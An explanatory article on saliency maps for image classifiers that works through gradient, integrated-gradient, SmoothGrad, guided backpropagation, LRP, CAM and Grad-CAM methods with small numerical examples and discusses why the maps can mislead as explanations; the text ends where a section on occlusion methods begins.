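# Saliency maps in image classification and their weaknesses as explanations

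## What is a saliency map, and what is it meant to explain?

A saliency map is a heat map, laid over an image, that scores how important each pixel or region is to the output of an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. If the classifier labels a photograph "Siberian husky", the map might be bright over the dog's face and dark over the garden behind it. People make these maps because the best classifiers are deep neural networks, which compute their answers through millions of arithmetic steps that nobody can follow by reading them. The map summarizes those steps in a picture that a radiologist or an engineer can understand quickly.

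Researchers disagree about how much a saliency map explains. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) objects that a map leaves out what the network did with the region it marks. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025), who build saliency methods themselves, call the maps a cornerstone of visual explanation but find no consensus on what the maps are for.

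### From pixels to class scores

A computer stores an image as a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each number in a greyscale image runs from 0 for black to 255 for white, and a colour image has three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A classifier takes in all these numbers and computes one number for each category it can assign.

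The network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) examined in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* is a convenient example because it is small by present standards and some of the first heat maps of this kind came from it. Its input is an image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Its output is a score for each of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet contest, a standard test built on labelled photographs.

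It is a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the image. A filter is a pattern of weights, here 7 pixels square. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the pixels underneath and adds up the products, so the sum is large where the image resembles the pattern. The network then sets negative sums to zero, keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and evens out the contrast. This produces a feature map for each filter, a grid of activations showing how strongly the filter's pattern appeared at each place. The first layer has 96 filters and so produces 96 feature maps, each 55 cells by 55.

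Later layers run their own filters over the previous layer's feature maps. The grids shrink and the patterns grow more complex. Zeiler and Fergus found corners and edges in the second layer, textures in the third, dogs' faces and birds' legs in the fourth, and whole objects in the fifth. One feature map in the fifth layer responded to the grass in the background, regardless of the object in front of it. These patterns emerge in training, without anyone specifying them by hand, as an algorithm adjusts the weights over 1.3 million labelled photographs to make the right labels more probable.

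After the fifth layer the network holds 256 feature maps of 6 by 6 cells, and its last layers combine those 9,216 numbers into one class score (also called a logit) for each category. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(S_c)}{\sum_k \exp(S_k)}$$

Here $S_c$ is the score of class $c$, and the sum runs over all classes. A map of the probability can differ from a map of the score, because the probability also depends on the scores of the other classes. Suppose a classifier has only two classes, and "husky" scores 4 and "wolf" scores 2. The probability of "husky" is then 88%. If a change to the image lowers the "wolf" score to 0, the probability of "husky" rises to 98%, although its own score is still 4. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred scores for this reason when they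 generated images typical of a class, and they based their saliency maps on the class score too.

Many newer classifiers are vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. It then uses attention, which updates each token with information from all the others, weighted by values that the network computes for each image. Like older classifiers, it outputs a list of class scores.

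### Two meanings of the term

A saliency method takes a classifier and an image made up of $d$ numbers, and returns importance scores $a_1, \dots, a_d$ for one chosen output. The saliency map shows these scores as colours. Each map is specific to an image, a classifier and usually a class, so the same photograph can have one map for "pomeranian" and another for "tennis ball". *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the broader name feature attribution, which also covers importance scores for words or for the columns of a table.

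The term "saliency map" was used in research on human vision before it was applied to image classifiers. There, it means a map of how conspicuous each place in a scene is to a viewer. Itti and Koch (2001), in *Computational Modelling of Visual Attention*, trace the idea to a model that Koch and Shimon Ullman proposed in 1985, in which attention moves from the most conspicuous place in the scene to the next most conspicuous. They give the example of a red dinner jacket among black tuxedos. This kind of map doesn't involve a classifier, and the jacket that viewers notice first in a photograph may be useless to a program deciding whether the picture contains a poodle.

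Researchers can test the older kind of map, which predicts where people look, against eye-tracking records. This work continues, and *Raising the Ceiling* (Agrawal, Hollmann and Kümmerer, 2026) improves the method for turning those records, typically from about 15 observers per image, into a standard for comparison. The newer kind, which is meant to explain a trained classifier, is harder to test because there is usually no record of the correct importance scores.

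The newer meaning grew out of work that predates the boom in deep networks. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) proposed explaining a single decision by measuring how the predicted probability responds to a tiny change in each input. They tested this on a classifier that distinguished handwritten 2s from 8s in images of 16 by 16 pixels. The maps marked the strokes one would have to add to a 2, or remove from it, for the classifier to label it an 8. Because the classifier gave no probabilities, they computed the maps on a stand-in model that agreed with it on 98% of the test digits. In November 2013 Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over photographs and mapped how the probability of the correct class changed with the square's position. A month later Simonyan and colleagues applied much the same calculation as Baehrens's group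 to a deep network trained on ImageNet. They credited the earlier work and called the result an "image-specific class saliency map".

### Different questions for the same map

"Importance" can refer to more than one quantity. Wang and colleagues point out that it has no rigorous mathematical definition, and that one prediction alone cannot determine $d$ unknown scores. Every method therefore has to add its own assumptions, and whether these are the right ones depends on what the person looking at the map wants to know.

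The evidence for a class often lies in the object itself. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to locate objects and entered the results in the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which is respectable for a network trained without marked object positions. But a map can locate a dog well without revealing much about why the network classified the image as "dog".

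Someone else may want to know whether the answer would change if a region were missing. In Zeiler and Fergus's photograph of a pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face with the grey square made the probability of "pomeranian" fall sharply, and the network's top answer became "tennis ball". The answer depended on the obvious evidence. In a photograph of a car, however, the strongest feature map in the fifth layer responded to lettering on the car, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel. Heat maps of the strongest activity and of what the answer depends on would therefore mark different parts of the car, and both would be correct.

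They differ even more when the evidence is redundant. Suppose a classifier needs to find only one of a cat's ears to answer "cat". Covering either ear alone changes nothing, so a map built by covering one ear at a time marks neither, even though covering both would change the answer. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2025), in *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous*, point out that a map could mark every relevant input or only a smallest sufficient set, and that its makers seldom specify which. They tested saliency methods on small logical puzzles, where it is possible to work out which inputs carry the needed information, and no method captured all of it in every scenario. Logical puzzles differ greatly from photographs, but photographs, if anything, contain more redundant cues. Covering part of an image with a grey square also adds something to the picture. When the prediction drops, as Wang and colleagues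 note, it is hard to separate the effect of losing the evidence from that of the noise introduced by removing it.

A heat map also shows little about how the network used the region it highlights. A bright patch over a husky's muzzle could mean that the network responds to the colour of the fur, the shape of the nose or the contrast between the two. What counts as an explanation also depends on the alternative in mind. Elisha and colleagues distinguish "Why husky?" from "Why husky and not shih-tzu?" and from "Why dog?". Fur texture may distinguish the two breeds but be irrelevant to whether the animal is a dog or a cat. Most saliency methods address only questions about a single class, such as "Why husky?", so a reader who has a comparison in mind can easily misread the map.

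An engineer may also want to know whether the classifier relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but is not what the classifier is supposed to use. Rudin cites a medical case in which John Zech and colleagues noticed that their network was picking up the word "portable" printed on X-ray images. The word identified the type of X-ray machine and was unrelated to the anatomy in the picture.

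A map that lights up such a word looks like an ideal alarm. *Feature salience*, a paper of 2026, urges caution about this inference.

In the best-known success story, from 2019, a saliency map highlighted a photographer's watermark in a task of telling horses from cars, and the researchers then found that the watermark was specific to one class. *Feature salience* (2026) recounts that people merged these two observations into a belief that saliency maps systematically reveal shortcuts, although a highlighted feature need not be informative for the task at all. On this view, the map gave the researchers reason to suspect a shortcut, but they had to check the training data to confirm it.

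### Post hoc, interpretable, faithful, plausible

Most saliency maps are post hoc explanations, computed after the classifier has been built and trained without them. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) says the main advantage of post hoc explanations is that they don't reduce accuracy, because the classifier is unchanged. He also warns that people can optimise post hoc methods, deliberately or not, to produce misleading but believable explanations.

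The alternative is an inherently interpretable model, one whose designers constrain it so that its own computation serves as its explanation. Rudin's simplest example is a list of three if-then rules that predicts re-arrest from a person's age, sex and number of earlier offences. Anyone who can read the rules can see how the model reached its prediction. Rudin concedes that interpretability is much harder to define for images, but holds that designers can build some forms of it into a network without losing accuracy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, add that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone has checked it. Their example is attention, which some researchers had treated as inherently explanatory and others had come to doubt.

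Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model actually computes, and plausible if it looks right to a person. Their paper is about language models, but the distinction applies equally to images. Wang and colleagues mention a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. If this classifier labelled a husky standing in snow as a wolf, one saliency method might highlight the animal's muzzle and ears, and another the snow. The first map would be plausible, because a person would look at those features, but it would be wrong about this classifier. The second would be faithful, though it would seem broken at first sight. Anybody who chose between the two methods by the look of their maps would pick the one that hides the classifier's reliance on snow.

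Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, since explanations simplify and so lose information. They would rather measure whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. Rudin starts from a similar premise and concludes that high-stakes decisions should not rest on explained black boxes. There is still no agreed way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on language models, describes it as an open validation problem, since the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary with the task and the model.

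## How is a saliency map computed from gradients?

The saliency map that Simonyan and colleagues introduced for deep networks shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel. One could measure this by raising a pixel's red value by a tiny amount, running the classifier again, and dividing the change in the class score by the change in the red value. This ratio is a partial derivative. A derivative of 5 means the score rises five times as fast as the red value, −5 means it falls at that rate, and 0 means a tiny change has no effect. The gradient of the class score is the list of these derivatives, one for each color value in the image.

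Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in a single backward pass. It starts at the class score and works back to the pixels, multiplying by each layer's derivative along the way. For an image of 150,528 numbers, testing each one separately would take 150,528 extra runs of the classifier. Training uses the same algorithm to find derivatives with respect to the weights, but a saliency map uses derivatives with respect to the pixels and leaves the trained weights unchanged.

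A colour pixel has three derivatives, one each for red, green and blue. Simonyan's map drops their signs and keeps the largest:

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} \left| \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I_{ijk}} \right|$$

Here $I_{ijk}$ is the value of colour channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $S_c$ is the score of class $c$. A pixel with derivatives of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets a saliency of 0.7. Simonyan's group made each published picture by averaging the maps of ten cropped and mirrored copies of the photograph.

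They gave two reasons for treating the gradient as a measure of pixel importance. First, near the given image, the class score is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the gradient as its weights. Second, the pixels with the largest derivatives need to change least to move the score most, and the group expected such pixels to lie on the object. That expectation is a guess about photographs and doesn't follow from the mathematics. The plain gradient map is still used as a baseline, for example in Gu, Wang and colleagues (2026), *A Good Initialization Is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution*, where methods that search for the best regions to mask scored far better.

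### Sensitivity and contribution

A classifier with three pixels and no hidden layers is enough to show what a gradient leaves out. Suppose its class score is

$$S = 3x_1 + x_2 - x_3$$

and the image is $(1, 0, 2)$. The score is $3 + 0 - 2 = 1$. The gradient is $(3, 1, -1)$, which is just the list of weights, and Simonyan's map is $(3, 1, 1)$. Any other image would produce the same map, including an entirely black one. For a linear classifier, then, the gradient describes the classifier and contains no information about the image.

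Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value, which gives $(3, 0, -2)$. These numbers add up to the score of 1. The second pixel gets 0 because it was black and added nothing to the score, although the score would have changed if the pixel had been brighter. The third pixel had the same saliency as the second in Simonyan's map, but its negative value here marks it as evidence against the class.

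Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, recommended this product because it gave much better pictures than the gradient alone. They interpreted it as an estimate of how much of the output would disappear if the input were set to zero. The estimate is exact for the three-pixel classifier, but it may be wrong for a deep network because it assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the image and zero.

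Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, use two investments to illustrate the difference between the gradient and the product of gradient and input. Suppose someone puts $100,000 into an investment that multiplies by 1.05 over ten years and $1,000 into one that multiplies by 10. The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for only $10,000. Ancona's group call the gradient a local attribution and the product a global one. They argue that people who want an explanation usually want the global kind, which measures the effect of a feature's presence on the output.

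Multiplying the gradient by the input gives any pixel whose value is 0 a score of 0, whatever the network did with it. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight the ball. The image's encoding determines which pixels disappear. Simonyan's network, for instance, received images with the average training image subtracted, so 0 meant an average pixel rather than a black one.

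### Saturation and integrated gradients

Deep networks add a problem that the three-pixel classifier doesn't have: evidence can stop mattering at the margin once there is enough of it. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show this with a network that has one input and one ReLU, the operation that replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone:

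$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output equals $x$ from $x = 0$ to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the function is flat, so the gradient and gradient times input are both 0. Both methods therefore score $x$ as irrelevant, although it is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

A gradient can miss inputs that matter when the output has saturated, meaning that small changes to those inputs no longer affect it. Covering one input at a time can miss them too. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs whose output stops rising once the inputs add up to 1. When both are 1, the gradient is zero for each, and setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged. Similarly, a classifier that needs only one ear to recognise a cat will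 still recognise it when the other ear is covered. Sundararajan's group reports that, for photographs, this flattening of the output causes gradients to concentrate on irrelevant features.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, collects the gradient over a whole range of inputs. It starts from a baseline, a reference input that stands for the absence of information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input. With a black baseline this amounts to fading the photograph in from darkness. The method computes the gradient at each stage, averages the results, and multiplies the average by the difference between the input and the baseline:

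$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the image, $x'$ the baseline, $F$ the output to be explained, and $\alpha$ the position along the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image.

For the saturated network with $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line, where the function is still rising, and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by $2 - 0$ gives 1, which is how much the output rises from the baseline to the input. For the three-pixel classifier with a black baseline, the gradient is the same everywhere along the line, so integrated gradients gives $(3, 0, -2)$ again. Ancona's group proves that the global methods they study all agree on linear models.

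The scores always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property is called completeness. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it gives the size and sign of the scores a meaning, because each pixel's score is its share of a known total. It also provides a way to check the arithmetic, since a computer replaces the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. In the saturated example, five evenly spaced points give 0.8 and 25 give 0.96. Sundararajan's group found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the difference in outputs, and they advise users to compare the two and add points if they don't match.

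Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is $(0, 0)$ and the input is $(1, 3)$, so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first input, because that input is the smaller one all along the line from the baseline. The Shapley–Shubik method, from the economics of cost sharing, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could change from their baseline values, and assigns half the rise to each. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one to the other.

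To narrow the choice, they set out axioms, which are properties they think any method should have. If the image and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score. The plain gradient violates this axiom in the saturated network. Two networks that give the same output for every input must also get the same maps, even if their layers are arranged differently. Further axioms, including equal treatment of inputs that play the same role, leave integrated gradients as the only option among methods that add up gradients along a single path. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that several different sets of axioms now lead to the same method, which strengthens the case for it. However, each proof assumes a particular class of methods and a particular path, so the result depends on those assumptions. The user also has to choose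 the baseline, which can change the map.

Sundararajan and colleagues also acknowledge that their method estimates the relative importance of the inputs but doesn't address how the inputs interact or what logic the network applies to them.

### Noise and SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs usually look speckled. Smilkov and colleagues show a map for a gazelle in which bright dots are scattered over the picture and match the animal only roughly. They write that the scattered pixels may really be central to the network's decision, but they think it more likely that the gradient changes erratically between nearly identical images.

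To test this, they added a little random noise to a photograph and moved in tiny steps from the original to the noisy version. No person could tell the two apart, and the network classified every image along the way correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel's red, green and blue values varied widely, even relative to the largest derivative in the image. The gradient at any one point on that path therefore depends partly on random differences too small for a person to see.

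SmoothGrad averages the accidents out. It makes $n$ copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and takes the mean:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{s=1}^{n} M_c(x + g_s), \qquad g_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Here $M_c$ is the map for class $c$ and each $g_s$ is a fresh sample of noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Smilkov's group got the best-looking maps with $\sigma$ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. The procedure can be combined with any other gradient method, and training the network on noisy images sharpens the maps further.

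SmoothGrad doesn't fix saturation. In the one-input network at $x = 2$, with noise of standard deviation 0.2, the sloping part of the function is five standard deviations below the input. Practically every noisy copy therefore has a gradient of 0, and so does their average. Smilkov's group also combined SmoothGrad with integrated gradients and found the maps more coherent than those from integrated gradients alone.

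The evidence that the smoothed maps are better is weaker than the evidence that gradients fluctuate. Smilkov and colleagues had no correct maps for comparison, so they inspected 200 images by eye and judged, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object and not on the background. This tests whether a map looks plausible, and a map that correctly marked the snow for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would fail. They offered their explanation of the noise as a conjecture and asked for further evidence. Eight years later, *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) uses SmoothGrad with about 50 copies, but still describes it as uncertain whether the noise reflects real features of the network or a limitation of the method.

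### Changing the backward pass

Another way to get a cleaner picture is to change backpropagation itself, as guided backpropagation does. The method was developed to address a problem with the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which Zeiler and Fergus had used to project the activation of a single unit (one cell of a feature map) back onto the pixels. Pooling layers keep only the largest value in each neighbourhood, and the deconvnet relies on a record of where each of those values was found. In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) built a network without such layers, and the deconvnet no longer produced sharp, recognisable shapes for its higher layers.

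Simonyan's group had already shown that a deconvnet and an ordinary gradient do nearly the same thing and differ only at the ReLUs. Let $x$ be the number that entered a ReLU when the network classified the image, and $R$ the signal that reaches the same ReLU on the way back. The notation $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ means 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The signals that continue towards the pixels are

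$$\text{gradient: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0]$$

$$\text{deconvnet: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

$$\text{guided backpropagation: } R \cdot \mathbf{1}[x > 0] \cdot \mathbf{1}[R > 0]$$

Four units with made-up numbers show the effect:

| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C | Unit D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number entering the ReLU ($x$) | 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 |
| Signal on the way back ($R$) | −2 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
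| Output of the gradient rule | −2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of the deconvnet rule | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Output of guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Guided backpropagation passes a signal back only through unit C, which was active and pushed the score up. This makes the maps much sharper, and the method works with or without pooling layers. However, it discards the effect of unit A, which was also active but pushed the score down. The true gradient includes that effect. Springenberg's group note that their method doesn't compute a true gradient, and Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje point out that it can miss inputs that count against a class.

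Sharpness was also a poor guide to other qualities. In Smilkov's comparison, guided backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but often failed on images with uniform backgrounds. It was also the least class-discriminative method. For a picture with both a cat and a dog, its "cat" and "dog" maps differed less than those from the other methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) later found that guided backpropagation's maps hardly changed when they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones.

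Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) sends the class score itself backwards instead of a derivative. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total to stay the same from layer to layer, and in their basic rule each unit receives a share in proportion to what it fed forward:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hj}} R_j$$

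where $a_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ its weight in unit $j$ of the next layer, and $R_j$ the relevance that unit $j$ has already received. In the three-pixel classifier the pixels fed forward 3, 0 and −2, so they get back 3, 0 and −2, which is gradient times input again. This is no coincidence: Shrikumar's 2016 paper proves that the basic rule reduces to gradient times input throughout a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs and similar piecewise-linear operations, provided that the sum in the denominator includes each unit's constant term, or bias. DeepLIFT, the method that Shrikumar's group developed, compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input and passes the differences back, so it gives the saturated input its full score of 1. With a reference of zero and no biases, DeepLIFT too reduces to gradient times input in a ReLU network, as Ancona's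 group show. When these maps agree on such a network, their agreement is a matter of algebra and doesn't count as independent confirmation. Other versions of LRP do differ. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) finds the equivalence for the version with a small stabilising number in the denominator, but treats separately a version that handles positive and negative contributions by different rules. In practice people mix the two, as in *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, a study of tissue images.

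### From numbers to a picture

All of these methods produce numbers that someone still has to turn into colours. Smilkov and colleagues found this step "surprisingly nuanced" and warned that it can strongly affect a viewer's impression.

Drawing a saliency map as a picture can discard the sign of each pixel's score. If the map shows absolute values, the scores $(3, 0, -2)$ become $(3, 0, 2)$, and the third pixel looks like fairly strong evidence for the class even though it lowered the class score. If the map shows only positive scores, like the ones Shrikumar's group printed in 2016, the scores become $(3, 0, 0)$ and the third pixel disappears. A two-colour scale preserves the sign by showing positive and negative scores in different colours.

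For plain gradients, there is a good argument for dropping the sign. A positive derivative means that brightening the pixel would raise the score. As Smilkov's group explain, a white ball on a dark background would have positive derivatives and a dark ball on a bright background negative ones, though both are equally good evidence for "ball". They found absolute values clearer for ImageNet photographs, but the sign was informative for handwritten digits, which are always white on black. In gradient times input and integrated gradients, a negative score is supposed to mean evidence against the class, and taking absolute values removes that information. Readers should still be cautious about colours that show the sign, because Ancona's group found that on Inception v3, a large ImageNet network, all the gradient-based methods they tested were poor at predicting whether a pixel's effect was positive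 or negative.

In a colour image, each pixel has three scores, one per colour channel, which have to be combined into one. Simonyan's rule takes the largest absolute value, while Shrikumar's group used a plain sum in 2016. If the scores are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, Simonyan's rule gives 0.5 and the sum gives 0.

Clipping limits the effect of extreme values. A few pixels usually have far larger gradients than the rest, so if the brightest colour stands for the largest value, almost everything else looks black. If the largest value in a map is 100 and most of the animal scores around 5, the animal appears at about 5% of full brightness. Smilkov's group recommend capping the values at the 99th percentile, the level that only 1% of pixels exceed. If that level is 10, the animal appears at about 50% and its outline becomes visible. However, the top 1% of pixels, about 500 in a 224 by 224 image, then all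 look equally important.

Rescaling a saliency map hides how strong the evidence was overall. Adebayo's group rescale each map to fit between −1 and 1 before they display it, and acknowledge that this conceals completeness. Two integrated-gradients maps whose scores add up to 0.9 and 0.09 can look identical, although the first accounts for ten times as much of the output. Adebayo's group argue that this doesn't matter to how people perceive the maps, but viewers can't tell how much the highlighted region contributed, because the map shows only relative importance within one image.

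Some of the detail in a map may also come from the photograph. Smilkov's group note that multiplying scores by pixel values can make an edge in the image appear in the map even where the scores have no edge. In their object-recognition examples, Sundararajan's group used the scores to brighten or darken the photograph itself. Feathers or fur look crisp wherever the scores are high, but that detail comes from the photograph.

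Saliency maps have no standard colour code. Ancona's group use red for pixels that support the class and blue for pixels that count against it. Sundararajan's group used green for support and red for the opposite when they applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Their map showed lesions with green rims and red interiors, and they concluded that the network was focusing on the lesions' boundaries. A doctor used to the red-and-blue scheme would take the red interiors for the evidence of disease.

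## How do class activation maps and occlusion produce a saliency map?

The gradient methods trace the class score back to individual pixels, while class activation mapping stops at the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. These feature maps are small grids, so the resulting saliency map is blurry, but it usually changes with the class. Occlusion methods cover parts of the image and record how the output changes, mostly ignoring the inside of the network.

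### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, worked with networks that end very simply. After the last convolutional layer, such a network reduces each feature map to its average over all positions, a step known as global average pooling. The class score is a weighted sum of these averages. Leaving out constants,

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k = \sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k \Big)$$

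Here $A_{ij}^k$ is the activation of feature map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, and $w_k^c$ is the weight of that feature map for class $c$. Both sides compute the same sum in a different order. The bracket on the right is the class activation map (CAM), which has one number for each position in the grid. Enlarging this map to the size of the photograph produces a heat map.

Each class has its own weights and therefore its own map. For a photograph of a domed building, the "dome" map marked the round upper part and the "palace" map the flat lower part. The numbers in each map add up to the class score, so the map accounts exactly for the network's last step, but it doesn't show which pixels made the feature maps respond.

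Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit of the layer before. Zhou and colleagues had to remove these layers and retrain. This raised the share of ImageNet photographs for which VGG's top answer was wrong from 31.2% to 33.4%. AlexNet's error rate rose from 42.6% to 51.1%, and adding two convolutional layers brought it back down to 44.9%. The maps also come from the retrained network, so one can't simply use them to explain the original.

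### Grad-CAM, step by step

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping), which replaces the missing weights with gradients. It therefore needs no retraining and works on any convolutional network whose output is differentiable.

The network first classifies the image in the usual way. Backpropagation then computes the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in the chosen layer, normally the last convolutional one. Averaging the derivatives over the $Z$ cells of a feature map gives that map's weight:

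$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Grad-CAM adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative totals to zero:

$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \Big)$$

Finally, it enlarges the grid to the size of the image by blending neighbouring cells. Suppose a layer has just two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells, with weights of 0.5 and −0.25:

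$$0.5 \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} - 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \;\xrightarrow{\text{ReLU}}\; \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The top left corner supports the class, and the bottom right corner counts against it equally strongly. The ReLU sets the bottom right corner to zero, the same value as the two corners with no evidence either way, so a viewer of the finished map can't tell evidence against the class from no evidence.

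Selvaraju and colleagues apply the ReLU because they want only the features that support the class, and they think negative cells probably belong to other objects. When they used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the error rate was 59.65% with the ReLU and 74.98% without it. This is a good reason to use the ReLU for finding objects, but the negative cells may still have mattered to the classifier. The same group recover them by reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging, and call the result a counterfactual explanation. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25, and the map shows only the bottom right corner. Removing what is there should make the network more confident of the class.

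For a network that ends in global average pooling, the Grad-CAM weights equal the classifier's own weights up to a constant factor, so before the ReLU the two methods draw the same picture. In other networks the weights are only an approximation, and the averaging can mislead. Suppose the derivatives for the first feature map are

$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The derivatives still average 0.5, so Grad-CAM again gives the top left corner a score of 1. But the derivative in that corner is negative, so raising the activation there would lower the class score. HiResCAM, a later variant, multiplies each activation by its own derivative and gives the corner a score of −2. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) point out in *SVD-Fusion CAM* that averaging treats a feature map as equally relevant everywhere. They consider this defensible when the object fills the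 frame, but not for a small lesion in a medical scan, because averaging dilutes the lesion's signal with the surrounding background.

Other variants avoid gradients. Score-CAM masks the image with each feature map in turn and uses the resulting change in the class score as that map's weight. This takes one run of the network per feature map, and Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found Score-CAM about eight times slower than the gradient-based methods.

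### Why the maps are blurry

Many networks shrink a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels to a last grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell stands for a block of 32 by 32 pixels. The heat map therefore has only 49 values, and enlarging it to 50,176 pixels makes smooth blobs but adds no information. If a dog's eye and the bridge of its nose fall in the same cell, no weighting of the feature maps can separate them. The edge of a blob comes from blending cells and needn't follow any edge in the photograph.

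A finer grid helps the map locate objects. Zhou and colleagues removed some of the last layers of GoogLeNet, another ImageNet network, which raised its final grid from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14. The modified network classified photographs less accurately but located the objects in them better. Even a 14 by 14 grid is too coarse for some objects. Selvaraju and colleagues show a picture in which the map missed the bicycles, probably because they were so thin.

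Earlier layers have finer grids, but they respond to local details such as edges and textures. Selvaraju's group found that the earlier the layer, the worse its map located objects. Combining several layers is a compromise. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues found that it made the brightest point of a map fall on the annotated object more often, by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and 1 point for the largest.

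Guided Grad-CAM adds detail by enlarging the Grad-CAM map and multiplying it, pixel by pixel, by a guided backpropagation map. In a photograph of a cat and a dog, guided backpropagation outlines both animals, but the Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" is close to zero over the dog, so the product keeps the cat's stripes and drops the dog. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers to name the object that each map was explaining. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. However, the stripes come from guided backpropagation, and Adebayo's group found that its maps stayed almost unchanged after they randomised the network's weights. Multiplying by the coarse Grad-CAM map restricts the detail to one region but doesn't make it more faithful.

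### Covering parts of the image

Sliding occlusion, LIME and RISE need only the classifier's outputs, so they work on a model whose weights are secret. Learned masks also alter the image, but they use gradients to decide where.

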